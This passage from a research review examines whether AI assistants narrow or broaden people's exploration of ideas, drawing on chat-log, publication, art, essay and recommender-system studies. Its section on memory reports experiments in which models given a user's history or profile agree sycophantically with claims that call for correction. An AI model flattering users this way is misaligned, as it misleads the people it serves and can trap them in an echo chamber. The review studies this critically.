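Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 AI agents discussed political and social questions. In each round, the agents consulted an AI "authority" that summarized the agents' opinions, and then updated their beliefs. On all four questions, the group ended up near one extreme. But the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority, so the simulation shows that such a feedback loop is possible, but not how often people behave this way.

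### Did new model versions reduce variety?

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in about a year of real conversations from WildChat, covering 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, mainly using a measure called lineage diversity. Most of their tests covered only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

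Over time, the variety of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues included all concepts, variety fell for both models, but it rose for GPT-3.5 after they removed conversations that looked like automated templates. All these trends combine messages from many people, so newcomers could have caused them.

Qiu and colleagues therefore looked for sudden changes when WildChat switched to a new version of a model. They used a regression kink design, which fits one curve to the data before the switch and another to the data after it, then tests whether the slope changes abruptly. For example, if variety rises by 0.01 a month until the switch and falls by 0.01 a month afterwards, the line has a kink at the switch but no jump. Gradual influences, such as people's growing familiarity with chatbots, should not produce a kink on that date.

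On the main measure, the slope turned downward at all three version changes that Qiu and colleagues could test. The evidence was weaker for the last GPT-3.5 update, with no statistically significant change on four of the six measures. The researchers describe the results as early-stage evidence, warn that other changes over time can distort this method's results, and say they are not certain why variety fell.

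Even a genuine kink would not show that the model had learned from its users, because a new version may write longer answers, refuse different requests or attract different people. Any of these could change users' messages without a feedback loop.

To check whether individuals changed, Qiu and colleagues analyzed the most active 1% of users. They estimated how the variety of each person's concepts changed with the number of version updates so far, controlling for the user's identity and language, the date, the amount of data and other factors. All six estimates were negative, meaning less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant (p < 0.05).

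| Measure | Data included | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity | All concepts | 0.50 |
| Lineage diversity | All concepts, without templates | 0.35 |
| Lineage diversity (main measure) | Moral, political and religious concepts | 0.07 |
| Depth diversity | Moral, political and religious concepts | 0.98 |
| Topic entropy | Moral, political and religious concepts | 0.035 |
| Jaccard distance | Moral, political and religious concepts | 0.030 |

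The six negative estimates are weaker evidence than six separate studies would be, because they come from overlapping conversations by many of the same people. The two significant results also came from measures that Qiu and colleagues consider secondary because they ignore how topics are related. Topic entropy fell by an estimated 0.106 per update. With natural logarithms, that is equivalent to about 10% fewer equally common topics.

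The effect of updates is hard to separate from the effect of time, because the number of past updates can only increase. The analysis treats any other change over time as linear, so if people's interests narrowed quickly at first and then more slowly, the estimated effect of the updates could include some of that narrowing. Qiu and colleagues consider the results moderate support for their hypothesis.

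In a separate exploratory analysis, greater use tended to go with less variety among the heaviest users and more variety among lighter ones. Qiu and colleagues suspect that people who found the chatbot unhelpful stopped using it, leaving lighter users who had found more to do with it. They also describe WildChat as free of self-selection bias, which is hard to accept because people chose both to use the site and to keep returning.

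### What chat logs leave out

A log cannot show what a person would have done without the assistant. It usually starts when the person begins using a chatbot, so it does not show what they were doing before. Comparing heavy users with light users does not solve this problem, because the two groups differ from the start. Researchers would need to compare users with similar people who did not have the assistant, ideally with access assigned at random.

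A log also misses exploration that happens elsewhere. Someone who stops asking Copilot about travel may have started asking ChatGPT, a friend or a travel agent. Conversely, a topic can be new to the log when the user was already exploring it elsewhere. In Karnam and colleagues' study, 60% of participants said they preferred AI tools to search engines for finding information. If they used to type their health questions into a search engine, moving those questions to ChatGPT would broaden their chat histories without adding to what they explored.

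Finally, a repeated topic can hide new ideas. Hicke and Tomlinson's categories are so broad that unrelated story plots fall into the same one. Zhu and colleagues' method is much finer, but it covers only the opening message of each session and leaves out any background text the person pastes in. If the story writer starts every session with "continue this story" and pastes in her latest draft, her request will look the same whether the draft is about the cannery or the shipwreck.

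## Published work before and after people adopt AI

Unlike chat logs, published stories, papers and pictures show that someone put work into an idea, and the record usually starts years before that person first used AI. If the short-story writer has published since 2015, a researcher can count the subjects she wrote about before and after she began using an assistant, and compare her with writers who never used one.

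Published work leaves out the ideas people dropped and seldom shows whether AI had a part in a given piece. De Rooij and Biskjaer compared essays and artworks from before and after AI tools spread, and found a small but significant fall in diversity between people. Dolan notes that they had only a few such studies to work with.

### Scientific papers that use AI

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Nature published the final version in 2026. The researchers trained a language model to predict from a paper's title and abstract whether its authors had used AI. The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

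To compare the topics of AI papers with those of other papers, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into an embedding of 768 numbers, using a model built for scientific texts. Within a discipline they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random, found the centroid of each sample, and measured how far the most distant paper lay from it:

knowledge extent = largest distance from any paper in the sample to the sample's centroid

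They repeated the draw 1,000 times and compared the medians. Drawing equal numbers, like rarefaction, keeps differences in sample size from affecting the comparison. The AI papers had a median knowledge extent 4.63% smaller than the others. It was also smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

Knowledge extent depends entirely on the outermost paper in a sample. A sample with 999 papers on lung cancer and one on volcanoes would score higher than a sample spread evenly over all of medicine. Hao and colleagues limited the influence of any single unusual paper by repeating the draw. They also calculated entropy, which was lower for AI papers. So AI papers covered a narrower range of topics and were also more concentrated within that range.

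Hao and colleagues conclude that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study, but their comparison does not show that any field shrank. Papers that share a method will often have narrower subjects than papers chosen without regard to method. A thousand biology papers that use electron microscopes would probably cover fewer topics than a thousand other biology papers, but that would not mean the microscope had narrowed biology. If the AI papers were in addition to everything else biologists were doing, the field's range of topics did not shrink. One check would be to calculate the knowledge extent of papers on nanotechnology, which Hao and colleagues already used as a comparison for citations.

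Most of the AI in this study is also very different from a chat assistant. The most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks that recognize images. About 4.8 million of the papers date from 2023 or later, and the results for those alone were similar, though Hao and colleagues call them preliminary. Even for these papers, they identify AI use from the title or abstract, so a chemist who asked ChatGPT what to study next and never mentioned it would end up in the comparison group.

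The "expanded impact" in the title refers to output and citations. Hao and colleagues did not measure whether individual scientists studied more or fewer topics after adopting AI.

### New combinations in the same places

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI scored higher on two measures of novelty, one of which captures unusual combinations of existing knowledge. These papers also received more citations in both the short and long term. The benefit depended on how scientists used AI, and papers that genuinely integrated it into their field's own problems tended to be highly novel.

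Both results can be true. Suppose 200 teams each apply a neural network to a different protein that nobody had analyzed that way. Every paper contains a new combination, but all 200 are close together on a map of biology. The protein may be a new topic for a given scientist or one they have worked on for twenty years, and neither study distinguishes these cases.

Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, comes closer to measuring the effect of assistants. Evans analyzed 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 and found that after ChatGPT's release, the range of ideas narrowed and null claims, which state that something has no effect, became much rarer. In a separate test, 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. No model proposed a null hypothesis unprompted, which makes assistants a plausible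 cause of the change in the literature. But ChatGPT reached every field at about the same time, so a before-and-after comparison of all papers has no unexposed control group.

In the ratings, scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. If they choose among an assistant's suggestions in the same way, a model that suggests more unusual ideas might do little to broaden what they pursue.

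### Artists and their most unusual work

Zhou and Lee's 2024 study of an online art platform is better suited to judging individuals because it follows the same people over time. It covers more than 4 million works by over 50,000 artists, some of whom began using programs such as Midjourney and DALL-E, which produce images from written descriptions. Zhou and Lee compared adopters' work before and after they began using AI with the work of a control group. Adopters' output rose by about 25%.

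Among artists who adopted AI, the average novelty of their pictures fell over time in both subject matter and visual style. *Artificial intelligence and the emergence of "generative synesthesia"* (Dolan, 2024) reports that peak novelty, which reflects an artist's most unusual work, rose for subject matter. Zhou and Lee interpret the higher peaks as a sign that artists were exploring ideas.

Some of that rise could come from volume alone. An artist who posts five pictures a month, each with a 10% chance of being highly unusual, has a 41% chance of posting at least one highly unusual picture that month. With AI she posts ten, each with a 7% chance. Her average falls, but her chance of posting at least one highly unusual picture rises to 52%.

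In a follow-up, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu compared AI-assisted artists with similar artists who had not adopted AI and found much the same combination. At first the AI-assisted artists contributed more novel works in total, because they produced more, but a smaller share of their works was novel. The extra novel works were concentrated among a subset of artists, so the typical adopter may have contributed none of them.

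Novelty here means difference from work already on the platform, not from the artist's own earlier work. Using the platform's records, a researcher could compare each picture with the same artist's earlier ones, which would come much closer to measuring a new-idea rate.

### College application essays

Applicants to American colleges write a personal statement meant to set them apart. *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* (Moon, Kushlev and colleagues) compared statements by 372,793 applicants to four universities before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The researchers did not try to identify which applicants had used AI, so the later group mixes users and non-users, and the comparison would tend to understate any effect on users.

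After the release, the vocabulary in the essays became more varied, but the ideas became less varied. Essays became more similar in meaning to other applicants' essays, which is homogenization. Sentences within an essay also became more similar in meaning, but this is harder to interpret because staying on one subject has the same effect. Neither result measures individual breadth, since each applicant appears only once and nobody knows what else they considered writing about.

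An earlier version, *Impersonal Statements*, reports checks that ruled out existing trends and the pandemic as explanations. In the same period, in June 2023, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions but allowed colleges to consider what applicants wrote about how race had affected their lives. The ruling gave applicants from minority groups a new reason to change what they wrote about, and the shift was strongest among them.

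The supporting experiments make AI a convincing cause. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports that students uploaded essays from before 2022, then used AI to revise them or generate new ones. Both methods produced essays with more varied vocabulary but less distinct ideas. Revised essays stayed more distinct than generated ones, which fits the laboratory evidence that people keep more variety when they supply the starting idea.

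Expert raters nevertheless judged the later essays more creative. In human writing, varied words and varied ideas tend to go together, so a rich vocabulary is a reasonable clue to original thinking. Moon and colleagues found that this link was weaker or reversed in AI writing. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, another version of the study, used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the change in ratings came through wording and how much through ideas. More varied wording raised the ratings by more than converging ideas lowered them. Such estimates can be wrong if something else that changed along with the wording, such as cleaner grammar, also impressed the raters.

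According to To Vima, an AI model trained on the experts' ratings learned the same preference, and showing the model many essays for comparison did not remove the preference. A study that used creativity ratings to track exploration could therefore report that exploration was widening while people's ideas were converging.

### How far finished text reflects the writer's idea

An assistant can affect a text even after the writer has settled on an idea. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied over 880,000 texts from seven datasets. They found that when models polished or rewrote the texts, the core content survived but the spread in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50%.

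This and the more varied wording of the application essays can both be true, because the essay study measured variety within a text and this one measured differences between texts. Suppose one applicant uses 55 different words per hundred and another uses 75. If an assistant rewrites both essays to use 72, the average rises from 65 to 72, but the 20-word difference between the applicants disappears.

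Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, dispute the claim that content survives. They took essays written in 2021, with expert feedback, and compared people's revisions with language models' revisions. People's revisions moved the essays' embeddings slightly and in different directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into an area that no human essay had occupied. This happened even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. Embeddings also respond to wording, so part of the movement may be stylistic. But in a separate experiment with people writing essays, extensive use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question.

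Researchers who have drafts as well as the published stories can check whether an assistant's editing has made two stories look more alike than the ideas behind them. If they have only the published stories, they may mistake a change in editing for a change in subject.

### Ideas that nobody gets around to testing

Published science also leaves out hypotheses that scientists consider but never test, and AI may be adding to these. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. Respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

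A laboratory that used to think of 20 hypotheses a year and test 10 might, with AI, think of 40 and test 12. Its backlog of untested hypotheses would grow by 28 a year instead of 10, but its publications would show only the two extra tests. Codreanu and colleagues find that the bottleneck has moved to physical experiments and to checking results. Hall likewise reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less in the laboratory.

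What gets tested then depends on which hypotheses people pick from the longer list. The survey found signs of both widening and narrowing, as respondents reported more insights from other fields but also a tilt toward safer questions. These are people's own impressions, without a comparison group, and a backlog can also grow because testing has slowed.

Scientists' conversations with ChatGPT suggest that AI influences this early stage. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics who used ChatGPT. When exploring research directions, the academics often asked it to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or criticize it. Few readers of the resulting papers could tell which ideas ChatGPT had suggested.

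### Who adopts AI, and what else was changing

| Study | Comparison | How researchers identified AI use | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | AI papers and other papers in the same discipline | AI methods in the title or abstract | Range of a group of papers |
| Evans | Papers before and after ChatGPT | Date | Range of science as a whole |
| Zhou and Lee | Adopters and a control group, before and after | Artist by artist | How unusual each artist's work was for the platform |
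| Moon and colleagues | Applicants before and after ChatGPT | Date, plus experiments with known AI use | Range within an essay and between applicants |

People who adopt AI differ from people who don't, and this can greatly affect comparisons of their output. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not. But when they matched 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 non-users who had similar early records, the users published only 9.61% more by the tenth year.

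Part of the original gap may come from the definition of an AI user, which included anyone with at least one AI paper. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of involving AI, a scientist with 100 papers would have a 53% chance of qualifying, compared with 7% for a scientist with ten. Hao and colleagues matched scientists on citations and output, but not on the breadth of their topics. Scientists who had already settled into a narrow, data-rich specialty might be the most likely to find a use for machine learning.

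Career stage complicates before-and-after comparisons of individuals. Liu and colleagues found in career records that successful people often explore first and focus later, so a scientist who adopts AI in mid-career might have narrowed their work then even without AI. In Hao and colleagues' data, the established scientists on AI papers were about 11% younger than those on other papers.

AI spreads fastest where data are plentiful. The correlation between a topic's use of AI and how often its papers mention data rose from 0.24 in the early decades to 0.43 since 2023. New data could therefore both draw scientists to a topic and make AI useful there, without AI causing the crowding. Hao and colleagues tested this by dividing topics into ten tiers by how often their papers mentioned data. AI papers covered a narrower range than other papers in every tier, so plentiful data cannot easily explain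 the whole difference.

Selection also affects the application essays. Times Higher Education's *Low-income students more likely to submit AI admissions essays* (2026) describes a review of tens of thousands of essays at a selective college, where language became more uniform after AI tools appeared. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) points out that such tools can substitute for tutors and essay coaches. Without AI, one applicant might hire a coach while another might have no help. If coaches push their clients toward the same few themes, switching to AI could make some applicants' essays more distinctive.

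Mistakes in identifying AI use can make a real effect look smaller or create a false one. Hao and colleagues' language model scored 0.875 against expert labels for 1,320 papers, where 1 would mean it found every AI paper and flagged no others. It wrongly flagged a geology paper that used "representing" and "deep" in their ordinary senses. A random sample of that size would contain only about ten AI papers. If the experts' sample had a larger share of them, the score is a poor guide to the full collection, where wrongly flagging just 0.5% of ordinary papers would mislabel about 200,000. Random mistakes would make the two groups look more alike, however, so they would hide narrowing instead of creating it.

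Detecting the use of a chat assistant by the words it overuses is riskier. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, found that words such as "delve" and "meticulous" became abruptly more common in unscripted podcast conversation after ChatGPT's release. In an experiment with 496 people, a brief chat led participants to adopt the chatbot's words. A writer may therefore use "delve" in a story she wrote entirely alone. This method would also miss someone who took her plot from ChatGPT but wrote every sentence herself, though her case matters more for exploration.

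Incentives to publish could narrow what scientists study, with or without AI. Issues in Science and Technology's *Charting a Course for AI in Science* argues that scientists are rewarded for speed and volume, which makes AI attractive whether or not it improves rigor. In a 2025 survey it cites, 58% of researchers used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 22% of American respondents expected AI to improve the quality of their work. A scientist under that pressure might choose quick, safe projects and adopt AI for the same reason. AI could also increase the pressure by letting competitors publish faster. To separate AI's effect from that of incentives, researchers would need to compare people who face similar incentives but differ in their access to AI.

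A sudden loss of access offers such a comparison because users do not choose when it happens. Italy lost ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, after its data-protection authority intervened. Researchers could compare Italian writers with Spanish ones before, during and after the block to see whether the Italians' choice of subjects changed. This might work for people who post stories or pictures every few days. It would reveal little about scientists, because most of their papers in April 2023 reported projects chosen long before. Some Italians could also get around the block, and people who had used ChatGPT for months might keep pursuing ideas it had given them.

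## Personalization, memory and the evidence from recommender systems

The language model behind an assistant keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. When an assistant appears to remember someone, its software has saved their past conversations, or a short profile based on them, and sends that to the model with the new request. So when the short-story writer asks for a plot in July, the model may also receive a note that she likes quiet stories about families.

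The note could easily narrow her exploration. The model may treat it as an instruction and suggest another story about a fight over a will. It may praise her plan for a twelfth family story when a frank friend would be unenthusiastic. If it ends its replies by proposing a next step, that step will probably extend what she is already doing.

But the same records show that she has never tried a ghost story and that she abandoned a shipwreck draft in March, which an assistant without memory cannot take into account. A reminder about the draft could stop her year's work from shrinking to one subject, although going back to it would not count as exploration. The effect on her range depends on how the software uses the records, and most of the direct evidence concerns ways it could narrow that range.

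### Memory and agreement

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether models agree more with people whose history they have. Thirty-eight American college students used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for about two weeks and sent it an average of 90 requests each. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic, or excessively agreeable, if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

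Each model answered without any history, with a student's conversations, and with a profile that a model had extracted from those conversations:

| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with conversations (percentage points) | Change with profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
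| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. Conversations unrelated to the student also raised agreement, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The students also rated how closely two models' explanations of government policies matched their own political views. Adding a student's history made no significant difference on average, but the match was closer when the model could guess the student's politics accurately.

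Because agreeing with someone is often correct, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or doubt. The researchers, who work at Meta, wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and sent them to 14 models. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user had little effect, so the presence of a profile alone did not explain the increase. The increase shrank to 2.4 points when a long series of unrelated science and coding questions separated the profile from the message.

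An assistant can become more agreeable without reducing exploration. An agreeable assistant will encourage the writer whether she proposes another family story or an opera about beekeepers. Agreement narrows her range only if most of what she proposes is familiar, or if an honest objection would have led her to try something new. In MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain warns people who talk to a model for a long time that "you may find yourself in an echo chamber that you can't escape". Neither experiment tested this, because both recorded the models' answers but not what the students did next.

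### Playing safe within a person's tastes

An assistant can also choose for a person, for instance by picking a film for the evening. According to Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School, AI tends to "play it safe within a user's preferences" (CBS News, *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*). Her remark refers to *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025), which compared a generic AI agent that had no information about the person with a personalized one that received a summary of their tastes.

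The first study used the records of 1,000 American Facebook users. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that one of these users already followed, and the researchers compared its choices with random picks from the same pairs. In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 items from catalogs of 150 movies, 150 books and 150 podcasts. Agents running GPT-5-mini then chose the same number of items for each person, and the personalized agent used a summary of that person's ChatGPT history.

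The table shows how the agents' choices differed from the comparison choices, in standard deviations. Distinctiveness means choosing less popular things. The last column measures how much the personalities of the pages' followers varied in the first study, and how far apart the items' descriptions were in embedding space in the second.

| Study and agent | Distinctiveness | Spread across categories | Other measure of variety |
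|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages, generic | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.12 |
| Facebook pages, personalized | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| Movies, books and podcasts, generic | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Movies, books and podcasts, personalized | +0.74 | No difference | −0.18 |

The generic agent gave different people much the same popular items. The personalized agent's selections differed more from person to person but tended to be narrower for each individual. The effects on individual variety are small. The first study cannot show whether people explored less, because every page on offer was already familiar to them. In the second study, neither measure of variety records whether a film was new to the person.

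Whether an agent chose items all at once or one at a time made a larger difference. Matz and colleagues had some agents work from the person's own selections in the same catalog. When such an agent chose everything at once, its spread across categories was 0.39 standard deviations below that of random picks, close to the 0.36 for people's own choices. When it chose one item at a time, with each pick added to the record of the person's tastes, its spread was 1.72 standard deviations below random. An assistant that saves every accepted suggestion as a preference could produce the same narrowing.

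Memory cannot be the whole cause, because the generic agent also fell from 0.10 below random picks to 1.05 below when it chose one item at a time. An agent filling twelve places at once can vary its picks, but one filling a single place may choose the safest item every time. The writer might therefore see more variety by asking for twelve plots in January than by asking for one every month.

The researchers observed people's own choices in only one part of the work. In the second study, participants browsed the catalogs in random order, in an order ChatGPT had chosen for a general audience, or in an order it had chosen for them personally. The variety of their selections did not differ significantly among the three groups. In this single session, personalization reduced variety when the AI chose from the options, but not significantly when it only reordered them.

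### Conversation starters

Some assistants suggest something to talk about before the user has typed anything. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ICEBREAKER for Conversational Agents*, describe a system for personalizing these suggestions that their employer, ByteDance, has put into use. One model reads summaries of a person's past sessions and picks out the interests most likely to draw them back. A second model writes a short list of opening questions based on those interests. During training, the system prefers lists with a high value of:

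value of a list = average predicted engagement + λ × diversity

Diversity is the average embedding distance between the questions in the list, and λ sets its weight. Zheng and colleagues evaluated the finished lists by counting distinct keywords and interest categories. With the model they eventually used, simple prompting produced lists that covered 6.23 categories. Training on users' reactions without the diversity term reduced this to 2.37, while the full system, which includes the term, covered 5.28.

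These scores each measure a single list, so they don't measure repetition across lists. If the writer saw the same four unrelated questions every morning for a year, each list would score well even though she had seen only four ideas.

The system's definition of an interest also favors familiar subjects. The first model learns from cases where a person returned to an earlier subject, and it treats subjects they never revisited as examples of what to avoid. In the paper's example, a user's history includes anime, cosplay, AI and the translation of a Latin article on philosophy. The system discards the translation as noise and suggests three questions about anime or cosplay and one about running AI models.

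In a randomized test lasting more than a month, the starters increased clicks by about 9.4% and the number of days people used the assistant by about 0.18%. (The abstract gives figures ten times as large because it prints rates per thousand as percentages.) The test did not measure whether people's later conversations covered more subjects or fewer. ByteDance could probably find out from its existing data, since the software that detects a return to an old interest could also count sessions that match no earlier interest.

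### What recommender systems did to people's range

Researchers began measuring exploration across sessions on film and music services long before assistants had memory. *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), by Nguyen and four colleagues, used users' descriptive tags to compare films on the site MovieLens. Over time, MovieLens showed people a slightly narrower set of films, but the narrowing was weaker for those who watched what it recommended.

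GroupLens, the laboratory behind MovieLens, announced the result under the title *Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity*. The title goes further than the evidence because users chose whether to follow recommendations, and adventurous viewers may have been more willing to do so. The simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues produced a similar pair of results.

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, studied over 100 million listeners. They placed songs in an embedding space according to which songs people put in the same playlists, then calculated a generalist-specialist score for each listener:

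GS = Σ wⱼ cos(sⱼ, μ) ÷ Σ wⱼ

Here sⱼ is the embedding of song j, wⱼ is the number of times the person played it, and μ is the average of the embeddings, weighted by plays. The score is close to 1 for a specialist, whose song embeddings all point in nearly the same direction as the average, and lower for a generalist.

For both of the writers whose sessions illustrated the other measures, the score rises from 0.41 in month one to 0.62 in month two.

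On Spotify, most people's listening was more varied when they chose the music than when an algorithm did. People whose listening became more varied over a year also moved away from algorithmic playlists. Anderson and colleagues caution that the algorithm may not be the cause, since people may use recommendations when they want more of the same and search when they want a change. *Follow the guides* (2021) reports that, among listeners who relied heavily on algorithms, listening was more repetitive through algorithmic recommendations than through editors' recommendations.

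People's scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.72 between consecutive months and 0.56 after a year. At similar levels of activity, generalists were up to 25 percentage points less likely than specialists to leave Spotify within a year, so studies of long-term listeners have the same selection problem as studies of long-term chatbot users.

### The podcast experiment

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) could test cause and effect because Spotify assigned recommendations at random. For two weeks in 2019, 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on Spotify saw a row of ten suggestions on the home screen. One group saw suggestions based on their music history, and the other saw podcasts popular with people of the same age, gender and country.

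Personalization increased podcast listening by 28.9%. Among people who played at least one podcast, individual listeners in the personalized group heard a narrower range of categories (entropy was 11.5% lower). Differences between listeners grew by 6.0%, whereas many single-session experiments with AI suggest that it reduces collective diversity.

Personalization also led 36% more people to try a podcast, which complicates the individual result because these extra listeners may have had narrower tastes from the start. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast in either group, and found that their entropy fell too, meaning they heard a narrower mix of categories. If the calculation instead includes everyone and gives non-listeners an entropy of zero, personalization raised average entropy by 21%, because more people tried podcasts, which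 were new to them on Spotify.

Podcasts that people found outside the recommendations, through search or their own library, were also 3.3% less varied in the personalized group. Most of the differences shrank quickly after the experiment, and some disappeared. But Spotify gave everyone the personalized version a few weeks later, so only the first part of the follow-up compares people with different recent experiences.

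The ten suggestions stayed the same throughout the experiment, and the row disappeared as soon as someone played a podcast, so the experiment did not test a feedback loop. An assistant with memory, by contrast, would use the writer's reaction to one plot when it suggested the next.

### How far the analogy goes

Only some of this evidence concerns choices that people made themselves:

| Study | Whose behavior researchers observed | Period | Did it measure a person's range across sessions? |
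|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Models, plus people's ratings of answers | Single answers, after two weeks of chats | No |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Models | Single answers | No |
| Matz and colleagues | Agents, and people choosing from catalogs | One set of choices per catalog | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | Models, and users' clicks and activity | More than a month | No |
| Nguyen and Hui | Users, without random assignment | Users' rating histories | Yes |
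| Anderson and colleagues | Users, mostly without random assignment | One year | Yes |
| Holtz and colleagues | Users, with random assignment | Two weeks, plus follow-up | Yes |

The studies that measured range across sessions all covered films, songs or podcasts. Their results apply best to the parts of an assistant that work like a recommender, such as conversation starters, suggested next steps and agents that pick things for people. In those parts, an assistant that learns a person's tastes may well narrow that person's choices while keeping them different from other people's. The podcast experiment and the work by Matz and colleagues both suggest this.

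In ordinary conversation, a writer can tell an assistant "nothing about families this time" and see the change in the next plot, whereas a music service may need weeks of skipped songs to detect a change of taste. This helps only people who think to ask. In Xie and Qi's experiment with social-media feeds, people who could ask a chatbot for anything explored no more categories than people with a search box.

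A recommender is also limited to things that already exist. A film service will run out of films about cannery strikes after a handful and have to offer something else, but an assistant can keep producing cannery plots for as long as the writer wants them. It can also introduce the writer to an unfamiliar form through a familiar setting, by writing a ghost story set in the cannery even if no catalog contains one. An assistant could therefore narrow or broaden a user's exploration more than the recommender studies could have observed.

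Someone using a music service can sample an unfamiliar podcast in two minutes, but a writer working with an assistant may need weeks to try an unfamiliar kind of story, and she may want encouragement before she starts. An assistant can praise her ideas, which a playlist can't do. We therefore can't use recommender experiments to predict how months of agreement from an assistant affect people's willingness to try something new.

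## How to design a long-term evaluation

Researchers should decide what they are comparing before they recruit anyone. To learn whether the short-story writer explores more with an assistant, they need similar writers who work without one. If they want to know whether an assistant's memory narrows her range, the comparison group should instead use an assistant that has no memory.

Comparing two versions of an assistant is easier, but it can't show how using an assistant differs from not using one. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot used summaries of earlier conversations for one group, questionnaire answers for another and no personal information for the third. In two of the groups, people became less comfortable asking other people for advice. Because everyone had a chatbot,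 the trial can't show how much of this change the chatbot caused.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a trial that compared three versions of an assistant with each other and with no assistant. The researchers assigned 1,400 people to these four groups. But the people without an assistant had no tasks between the first and last surveys, while the others had 12 conversations about personal problems. In a study of exploration, people with and without an assistant should do the same kind of work and keep the same records.

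The "no assistant" condition also needs a definition, because someone who loses ChatGPT may open Claude instead. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 AI sites. Some participants brainstormed with colleagues instead. A trial of this kind therefore compares an assistant with whatever people use in its place. It also measures the effect of stopping, which may differ from the effect of starting. A writer who gives up her assistant, for example, keeps the plots and habits she got from it.

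Finally, the effect of having access to an assistant differs from the effect of using it. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 firms, half of whom received Microsoft's Copilot for six months. Access reduced the time people spent on email by 1.3 hours a week. Among people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks because they had access, the estimated reduction was 3.6 hours. A company deciding whether to offer an assistant needs the smaller figure, while a writer deciding whether to use one regularly would care more about the larger.

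### Whom or what to randomize

A long-term study should randomize people, or whole writing groups if the members share ideas. Researchers can also randomize tasks. METR (2026), an organization that studies AI capabilities, had programmers list tasks from their own projects and then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (2026) describes a trial in which each of 759 students used an AI tool before two of ten class discussions. These designs need fewer people because they compare each person with themselves, but they are vulnerable to carry-over effects. If the story writer gets the forged-painting plot during a week with the assistant, she may still be working on it the following week without the assistant, which would make her two weeks look alike.

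The hardest part may be finding people willing to go without AI. METR found that more programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those surveyed, 30 to 50% had held back some tasks for the same reason. Randomizing people would reduce the problem of held-back tasks, but METR expects it to increase refusals.

Writers may be more willing than programmers to give up AI, but few people would do so entirely for most of a year. A more realistic study would let everyone use AI for emails and recipes but ask one group not to use it for finding or developing stories. Cheating would be harder to detect than under a full ban, which researchers could enforce by blocking AI websites.

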